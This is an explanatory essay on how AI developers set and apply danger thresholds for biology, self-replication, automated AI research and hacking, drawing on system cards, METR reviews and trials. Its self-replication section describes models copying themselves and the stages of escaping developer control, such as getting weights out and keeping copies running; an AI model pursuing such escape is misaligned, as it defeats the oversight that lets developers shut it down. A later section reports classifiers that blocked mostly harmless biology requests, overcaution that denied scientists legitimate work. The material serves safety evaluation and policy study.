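In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that OpenAI, too, expected some successors of o3 to reach its High threshold, according to Fortune (2025). On 17 July the company released ChatGPT agent, a model related to o3 that can browse websites, run programs and carry out long tasks. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry but said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

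OpenAI's earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and ChatGPT agent was a little better. OpenAI believed that several recent improvements, each of which looked minor on its own, could together put a model over the threshold.

The test results do suggest a small step:

- On multiple-choice virology questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models. All of them, including the much older GPT-4o, beat the average human.
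- On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory instructions, it scored higher than earlier models but below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates.
- On questions about tacit knowledge, every model did better than four out of five experts with doctorates, but none matched the experts' consensus.

SecureBio found ChatGPT agent about as good as o3 overall, but better on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard questions of this kind, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any model with different weaknesses. More worryingly, its testers also found ChatGPT agent better than o3 at identifying the most effective ways to cause harm.

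OpenAI also asked seven specialists to spend three to five hours each with a version of the model without safeguards. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, and that less experienced people would still need practical skills and critical judgement. The model also got details wrong in ways that could waste months of a partly trained person's work and thousands of dollars.

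These were opinions, and OpenAI published no controlled measurement of uplift for this model. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, listed one such trial for Anthropic and none for OpenAI or the other five. (OpenAI's 2024 experiment had tested GPT-4.) Anthropic therefore had an uplift figure of 2.53, though an uncertain one, while OpenAI had only expert judgement and indirect tests.

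The commentary *ChatGPT Agent* observed that the model performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had released o3 in April without treating it as High. If capability builds up in small steps, no single model clearly crosses the threshold, and the company has to choose when to act. OpenAI could have treated o3 as High with nearly as much justification. Acting three months later was probably not a serious mistake, but the test results don't explain why OpenAI treated only the later model as High.

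Boaz Barak of OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company couldn't be sure of the danger. ChatGPT agent refuses requests that might be intended to help with a weapon, and experts review suspicious ones. *Risky Business*, a commentary from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI then treated GPT-5 as High for the same reason.

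OpenAI was much more confident that its model had not reached the higher threshold, Critical. Specialists from the firm Signature Science tried to use the model to design new threats. The model could summarise published research, but they found no significant uplift over existing resources and rated none of the conversations Critical. Anthropic likewise concluded that Opus 4 was still far from CBRN-4.

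### From written plans to the laboratory

A good written plan is little use to someone who can't carry it out, so researchers began to test novices in real laboratories. Anthropic ran a pilot in 2024 in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures. Those with Claude did no better than those with only the internet, but both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many experts believed. It acknowledged that the study was very small and the procedures were simple, and it helped fund a larger one.

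The larger study is the randomised trial whose results the superforecasters and virologists overestimated. It ran from June to August 2025 with 153 novices, who attempted five laboratory tasks. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did, as did five of the 76 with only the internet.

By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about nine percentage points in favour of the internet group to six in favour of the AI group. People with AI could have been anywhere from about a fifth as likely to succeed to 2.8 times as likely. The trial found no uplift on its main measure, but with only nine successes in total, it could not rule out a large one.

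People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have helped a little with individual steps, but not enough to get many novices through the whole sequence.

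The trial also undermines the tentative evidence from Anthropic's pilot. About 94% of the novices failed to complete the central tasks, whatever help they had, so practical skill looks like a serious barrier. However, a determined attacker could work for longer than one summer, and Anthropic's 2024 definition allowed up to a year.

The result came out in early 2026, after Anthropic and its competitors had released stronger models. Anthropic complained that more powerful models are available by the time a laboratory study ends. A trial can therefore show that an old model was safe, but a company needs to know whether the model it is about to release is safe. Researchers could shorten the delay by recruiting novices all year round and giving each new group the latest model. Each group would still need weeks in the laboratory, and small groups give wide confidence intervals.

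### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of two and a half years under its policy. The company had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and it gave biology as its example.

Anthropic's models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so the scores no longer showed whether the risk was low or high. The laboratory trial had also been inconclusive. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

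The ambiguity did not prevent Anthropic from protecting its own models, since its policy required it to act when in doubt. But Anthropic had also hoped the thresholds would help it persuade competitors and governments to act, by giving it evidence to show them when a model reached one. Being unable to rule out that a model had reached a threshold turned out to be a poor argument for action by others.

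Anthropic also credited the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, and said that other companies had adopted similar frameworks and, in some cases, similar classifiers for biological weapons. A threshold that nobody can test precisely can still make a company prepare safeguards in advance, but other people can't use it to judge how dangerous the model is.

In its rewritten policy of the same month, Anthropic kept thresholds for known and new weapons, which it now calls CB-1 and CB-2. The wording of CB-1 is close to that of the old CBRN-3 but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic made much larger changes to CB-2, which it revised twice in 2026.

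### How the threshold for new weapons changed

The table compares the wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), from February, with the wording that Anthropic introduced on 26 May and kept in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "significantly help" a threat actor | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
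| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | For example, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Possible damage | "far beyond" that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Compared with | No stated year | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

Under the May wording, a model crosses CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it to develop and deploy a new weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

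Anthropic's only stated reason for the change was to "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic describes the change as a clarification rather than a substantive revision, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of the system card for Claude Opus 4.8.

That description is hard to accept, because some models would cross one version of the threshold but not the other. A model that can replace a leading specialist in making a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 crosses only the May threshold. If a model greatly speeds up a team's work on a far more harmful weapon, but the team still needs its specialist, it crosses only the February threshold.

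So Anthropic lowered the bar for damage and raised it for the kind of help. The higher bar probably matters more for current models, because they are better at speeding up experts' work than at replacing experts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reported that Claude Fable 5, then its leading public model, could give a malicious actor "significant uplift" that they could not get elsewhere. The February threshold required that a model be able to "significantly help" a threat actor, so Fable 5 might have met that part of it. It is a separate question whether Fable 5 could have helped cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

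Anthropic changed the threshold only a few months before it described one of its models in terms close to the old wording. The timing looks suspicious, but the new wording is easier to test. There is no natural test for whether a model can "significantly help" someone. To test whether it can substitute for a specialist, researchers could compare a team that has the model with a team that has a specialist, using a harmless project of similar difficulty.

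### CB-1 but not CB-2

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and applies ASL-3 safeguards to it. In November, it reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Claude Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, but it has looser safeguards and Anthropic offers it only to approved organisations.

For Mythos 5.2, the evidence included an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on demanding research problems. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another concerned rare-earth metals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

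- Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.
- Of the 16 participants in each scenario, 13 in the bacteriophage group and 14 in the rare-earth group said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.
- No team's report has ever scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
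- The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that had little to do with the problem.

If 16 hours count as two working days, Mythos 5.2 made the experts roughly seven times as fast, nearly double the advantage that Opus 5.5 gave them. But the low feasibility scores suggest that it can't replace a leading specialist, and CB-2 now depends on whether a model can do that. Anthropic concluded that the model is very good at reviewing research and analysing data but a poor judge of which technical details matter.

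Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't reach CB-2, but he objects that Anthropic hasn't explained "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". He thinks the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. He considers its decisions mostly good, but each model is a modest improvement on the last, and he isn't convinced that this method will detect a dangerous step in advance. Anthropic had warned in its report on Opus 4 of a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes can hide the moment when a model crosses an important threshold.

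Anthropic's argument for not naming a number is that tests specified in advance could miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger required, and that its most accurate tests changed often. It stopped relying on such tests in October 2024 for these reasons. Its experience with Opus 4 supports this argument. The company had named 2.8 and 5 as limits for the planning trial, but one of them was unreachable and the margin of error covered both.

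Even so, Mowshowitz is right that without a number, outsiders can't tell a sound decision from a convenient one. Anthropic could publish a provisional figure, such as a feasibility score of 6 out of 10, and promise to explain why if it later disregarded that figure. The company could still use its judgement, but critics could see when it had changed its mind. Having specialists attempt the same projects without the model would also help, because the published comparison relies on people guessing how they or others would have done.

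Crossing CB-2 would also change less than Anthropic expected in 2025, when its policy anticipated that the corresponding threshold would require a new, stricter set of safeguards, ASL-4. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request, identify the most worrying routes to new weapons and share its recommendations with policymakers. By August it was already doing something like the first of these for Fable 5.

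### The cost of false alarms

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

Anthropic explained that harmful and beneficial work in biology can look alike. Developing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Skilled attackers can therefore disguise their requests as ordinary research. To make the classifiers harder to fool, Anthropic had them block a wide range of requests that were very likely harmless.

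In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its classifiers with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifiers. In its tests, this reduced the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifiers still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research, so by its own later standard, roughly 85% of the requests the old classifiers diverted were false alarms.

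Each false alarm did limited harm because the user still got an answer from Opus 5. It was a nuisance for someone asking about a blood test, but it harmed doctors and scientists who needed the stronger model more. Anthropic hasn't published how many people this affected or what work they lost.

Anthropic's alternative to a broad block on one subject was to wait for better classifiers, which it estimated would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for all users, not only biologists. The block was much less disruptive than that delay would have been. It was a sensible temporary measure, provided that Anthropic narrowed it quickly, and the company did so within months.

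After the August update, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Professional biologists and drug developers had the most to gain from the model, but Anthropic acknowledged that they could not yet use it for their research. The company has since introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists access to some Claude models, including Mythos, with looser safeguards for biology.

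## Thresholds for self-replication and automated AI research

The biological thresholds concern what a person might do with a model, but companies have also set thresholds for what models might do with little human help. The dangers include self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running there, and automated AI research, in which models take over the work of building their successors. Companies and scientists worried about self-replication first. By late 2026, most of the argument was about automated research, because Anthropic's models may already have crossed that threshold.

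### Self-replication

A developer can normally stop a dangerous model by switching it off, but not once the model has copied itself to computers the developer doesn't control. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, therefore treated early signs of this ability as a reason for ASL-3 safeguards, and set the threshold at success on half of a set of test tasks. OpenAI's first framework, three months later, covered a model's ability to survive and replicate under "model autonomy". In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, agreed on several red lines at a meeting in Beijing. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval or help.

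In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI models had crossed the self-replication threshold. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) describes their tests of two open-weight models of about 70 billion parameters, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. The researchers connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer, and told it to copy itself. One model produced a separate, running copy in about half of its attempts, and the other did so in nearly all of them.

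The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, introduced harder tests in *RepliBench* (2025). It divides replication into stages in which a model has to obtain money and computing power, get its parameters out of its developer's systems, install itself on new machines and stay running there. The best models could do many of the individual tasks, such as starting a rented server, but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The Institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving fast.

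The two teams disagree mainly because they count different things as replication. In the Fudan experiment, the model already had access to its own files, and it copied them and started the copy on equipment the researchers supplied. Anyone who installs an open-weight model does much the same thing, so the result shows that the models could do a routine task, but it doesn't show that they could escape anyone's control. The British tests added the obstacles a model would face in a real escape, and it has to get past all of them. If it passes each of four stages 70% of the time, and the failures are independent, it gets through all four in only 24% of attempts. The Fudan researchers were right that models could copy themselves, but a danger threshold based on that ability alone would be triggered too early.

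### From copying to research

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped self-replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards and added a threshold for AI research. It kept a checkpoint for general autonomy, under which a model that could do two to eight hours of a software engineer's work would get more tests, but not automatically more safeguards.

Anthropic says in its current policy that it concentrates on automated AI research because this could speed up progress so much that all the other dangers on its list arrive very quickly. It adds that AI research probably suits the strengths of current models and is easier for Anthropic to assess than research in other fields. Self-replication is a narrower danger, since an escaped copy does harm only if it has some other dangerous ability.

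Anthropic has since reworded the threshold several times.

| Version | What a model must be able to do |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, or dramatically accelerate AI progress |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate levels called AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in key fields, including AI |
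| 3.4, July 2026 | In AI research, replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the rate of AI progress |

In 2026, Anthropic removed the lower of its two levels, the entry-level researcher, as its tests were becoming less able to rule out that a model had reached it. A change made at that point deserves suspicion. However, the July version is more exact than earlier versions, and it defines "dramatic acceleration" clearly enough that an outsider with the right data could check for it.

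For the first route, "competitive" means within a factor of five of what the staff cost. The second route has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect AI progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. The second condition is fairly easy to meet because automation's role only has to be plausible.

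### What it means to double the rate of progress

Anthropic defines double the rate as making as much progress in one year as one would otherwise make in two. Its example starts with a year in which the company trains with three times as much compute and its methods become three times as efficient. Together these have the effect of a 9-fold increase in compute. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so at double the rate, a single year brings an 81-fold gain. In general, progress at *k* times the old rate turns a 9-fold year into

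yearly gain = 9^*k*

Doubling the rate squares the yearly gain, from 9-fold to 81-fold. Someone who thought doubling meant an 18-fold gain would set the threshold at only about 1.3 times the old rate, because 9^1.3 is roughly 18.

The 2025 versions instead used a fixed historical average as the baseline. Anthropic estimated that the average yearly gain from 2018 to 2024 was about 35-fold, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold in a year. A fixed average is easy to check, but over time it becomes a less accurate guide to what would have happened without AI help. The July baseline is more relevant, but Anthropic has to estimate it from its own records.

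Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the pace of AI progress. Researchers need chips for their experiments as well as time, and part of each year's progress comes from training on more compute. If researchers become twice as productive and nothing else changes, the pace will less than double.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models systematically for dangerous goals, pursue ambitious security projects, and publish risk reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, such as security that can withstand well-resourced attackers, but does not promise to meet those alone. The policy does not include Dario Amodei's November 2026 proposal to wait before a much stronger model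 helps build the next one.

### How Anthropic ruled out earlier models

Anthropic first tested its models on short research tasks, such as speeding up the code that trains a model. By early 2026 the models did so well that these tests could no longer show that a model was below the threshold. The company then relied on asking employees who used a new model heavily how much it helped them and whether it could replace a junior colleague.

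Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) judged the risk from automated research "very low". It described Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, as good at long software tasks but far from able to automate everything research requires. Anthropic also hoped to develop new assessment methods as the current ones became saturated.

METR reviewed this argument in May. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. The staff survey was small, with badly framed questions and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in such a small sample.

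A deeper problem with asking people how much AI helps them is that they can be wrong even about whether it speeds them up or slows them down. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, sixteen experienced programmers did some of their tasks with AI tools and some without. They thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when using them. The models of 2026 are far better, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI helps now, but METR still cited its earlier research as a reason to distrust the survey.

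METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The absence of reports is reasonable evidence against full automation, which would be hard to hide for long, but such reports might not appear if AI were greatly speeding up research inside one company. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also objects that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before automating it completely, which became the main question within six months.

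### Eight times as much code

By August, Anthropic had weakened its claim. In its next risk report, described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to its products and systems. It also said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed.

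Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. Anthropic cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried makes Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. For a rough idea of why, suppose that research output depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does, so that

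output = √(code × other work)

Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa. His assumption about quality is weak, because programmers who no longer type their own code may accept longer code.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more sceptical, describing a fourfold gain as very unlikely. Such a gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up altogether and have each technical employee do four hours of work in every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding.

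### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the acceleration more directly and published two documents on 5 November 2026. One estimates how fast Anthropic's models are improving, and the other reviews the August report's claims about automated research.

METR's staff had access to Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work and held around fifteen interviews. They also examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR is funded by donations.

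Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR did learn when each unreleased model became available to most Anthropic employees. Someone who sees only public launches would miss these models or date them too late, even though the models may already be helping to build their successors.

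For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had since March 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the earlier figures for Anthropic may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

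The policy's example shows how much these differences matter. The last column gives 9^*k*, assuming the index rises in step with the combined effect of compute and better methods.

| Estimate | Progress compared with before | What a 9-fold year becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's analyses | 1.1 | 11-fold |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 1.5 | 27-fold |
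| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81-fold |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 2.8 | 470-fold |
| Highest of METR's analyses | 2.9 | 585-fold |

The main estimate is just below the threshold, but the interval extends well to either side of it, so this index alone cannot show whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR also considered the other evidence and judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

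Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and a clear way to tell success from failure. Models may be improving more slowly at other parts of research, such as choosing which question to study. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers this an important limitation of the assessment.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The cause of the acceleration also matters under the policy. METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

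Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated aim was to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and even supporters of slower progress should share it, because publishing a list of what speeds up AI research would speed it up elsewhere. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence for them. But readers have to take the 80% largely on trust, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret much of the hidden evidence.

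Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the redacted evidence. The numbers in Anthropic's policy illustrate her reasoning. In a normal year, compute triples and methods become three times as efficient, which is a ninefold gain. Doubling progress means fitting two such years into one, which is an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, methods must become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of improvement at the normal rate. Cotra's own estimate is two and a half to three times the usual pace, which she widens to two to three because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

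Better methods come from experiments, and experiments need both researchers and chips. She assumes that the two matter about equally:

pace of new methods = √(research labour × experiment compute)

With the same chips, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten times, because a company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster. A tenfold gain here means each researcher does everything ten times as fast, which is more valuable than ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's employees informally reported a gain of about twelvefold.

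The agreement between ten and twelve offers only limited reassurance, because self-reports of this kind have been wrong before. Anyone who finds even a fourfold gain in labour implausible has reason to doubt that AI has doubled progress, and to suspect that the index exaggerates the acceleration or that much of it has another cause. But if AI also helps researchers choose better experiments, they need fewer chips for each discovery, and the required gain in labour is smaller.

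### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agrees with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning. A company can be improving its models twice as fast as before without any of them yet being able to cause a catastrophe.

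Anthropic was less certain than its public statement suggested. In August it told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version that METR read was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to make its own calculation and got 1.97 for one leading indicator. It thought that telling the public the speed-up was about twofold would have been more informative than saying it was below two.

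That criticism is fair, because a figure of 1.97 with a wide margin of error does not show that a company is below two. In 2025 Anthropic promised to treat a model as past a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Under that rule, its private estimate would have been enough to require the safeguards. The 2026 rule is based instead on what the company observes or expects, so a central estimate slightly below two can count as not crossing the threshold.

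In early November Anthropic moved closer to METR's view. It said in its IPO filing, which Cotra quotes, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra believes that it already has. The wording of the policy supports her on the second condition, since METR's 80% figure is more than enough to make it plausible that automation is substantially responsible. On the first condition the evidence is about evenly balanced. The company's incentives are also mixed, because rapid progress appeals to investors but crossing the threshold brings new duties and unwelcome attention.

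Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found the result unsurprising because Anthropic had already estimated speed-ups of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7 in its reports on recent models. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.) He was more surprised that so many people were surprised, including staff at METR. The AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz thinks people who now change their minds are right to do so, but should ask why their earlier estimates were too low.

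He also notes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. A single jump would not meet the threshold, which requires a trend that seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. He thinks this explanation fails once the unreleased internal models are included.

Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for giving METR access and accepts that the redactions were necessary to get any report at all, though he would have liked fewer. He endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena the full version from Anthropic, which would let elected officials see the evidence without giving it to competitors. He had also been fairly positive about the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he was grateful that the company had revealed alarming things it could have kept to itself, assuming it wasn't leaving out the worst.

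The threshold would be hard to apply even with better access, because nobody can measure a rate of progress until the progress has happened. METR needed about a year of scores to reach an estimate of 1.9, and its interval was still too wide to show whether the rate had doubled. If it had, Anthropic made two years of progress at the old rate while the evidence accumulated. The policy allows for this by also counting an acceleration that the company only expects, but an expectation is much easier to dispute than a measurement. Outside testers can't easily fill the gap by testing public models, either. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

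### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind draw the line

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a better research scientist than any human, or if it lets the company advance by a model generation, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. The framework lists self-replication only as a danger for further research.

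The second route to Critical resembles Anthropic's threshold, but requires progress at five times the old pace rather than twice. A company that had exactly doubled its pace would cross Anthropic's threshold and still be far from Critical. It might well have passed High, which OpenAI defines by the help that researchers get. Nobody has shown how much a mid-career assistant would speed up progress, so the two companies could report different results for equally capable models.

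The share of research tasks that a model completes unaided doesn't translate directly into a speed-up either, because someone has to check the work and redo what failed. Suppose that a task takes a person three hours and that checking the model's attempt takes half an hour. If the model succeeds a quarter of the time, the person spends an average of 0.5 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.75 hours on each task, hardly less than before. At a 50% success rate this falls to 2 hours, which makes the person 1.5 times as fast, and at 80% it falls to 1.1 hours, or 2.7 times as fast. The speed-up therefore grows slowly at low success rates and faster at high ones. The work that the model does badly would then hold up the project, which can't finish until people have done it.

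Google's 2025 safety framework set one of its AI research thresholds at the point where AI help makes progress substantially faster than the historical rate. This threshold is close to Anthropic's second route but has no number, so Google has to decide what counts as substantial.

Thresholds based on the rate of progress can also miss the automation of research. If new ideas get harder to find, as Cotra assumes, a company needs more and more research effort just to keep its pace. AI could supply all of that extra effort, taking over much of the research without speeding up the company's progress. Anthropic's first route would cover only the extreme case, in which models could replace its whole research staff.

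## Hacking ability and the models of 2026

Testers can measure hacking ability more directly than the pace of AI research, because a model that attacks a practice network either gets in or doesn't. Predictions of harm are also easier to check for hacking than for biology, because criminals break into computers every day and security agencies and companies count the break-ins.

### What the companies had written down

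OpenAI had defined both of its levels for hacking, High and Critical, in advance. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for useful software flaws and the attacks that exploit them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

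OpenAI's wording has varied. In December 2025 it described a High model as one that could, among other things, "meaningfully assist" with complex and stealthy intrusions. Assisting is a much lower bar than automating, so a model could be High under this description but not under one that requires automation.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had no threshold for hacking. In 2025 the company listed hacking only as a subject that needed investigation. Its 2026 policy covers four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, automated research, and misaligned models in high-stakes settings. In the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger wrote that hacking had "no formal rating, no RSP threshold tied to it". The blogger found this odd because hacking had caused more of the changes in Anthropic's risk report than any other subject.

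### The first model treated as High

OpenAI anticipated that its models would reach its High threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports two models' scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players break into a program to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In December, OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High. In the *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card*, OpenAI placed that model below the threshold but said it expected others to cross it in the near future.

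On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. As with ChatGPT agent in biology, the company had no "definitive evidence" and acted because it could not rule out the danger. It had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid discovery. OpenAI had a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

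OpenAI says that a model must pass the tests to reach High, but that passing is not enough. For example, the simulated network in one test had no defenders watching for an intruder. The tests could therefore show only that a model was not dangerous.

GPT-5.3-Codex also improved little on GPT-5.2-Codex in at least two of the tests. The two models did equally well in capture-the-flag contests. On CVE-Bench, which tests consistency on real web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. Yet OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough.

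OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-5.3-Codex less carefully than the system card did, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). The difference matters for later assessments of the threshold, because a model that a company treats as High out of caution may never have been High.

The precautions were light. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors sent risky traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect very few requests, so the precautions were reasonable even on weak evidence.

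### Claude Mythos Preview

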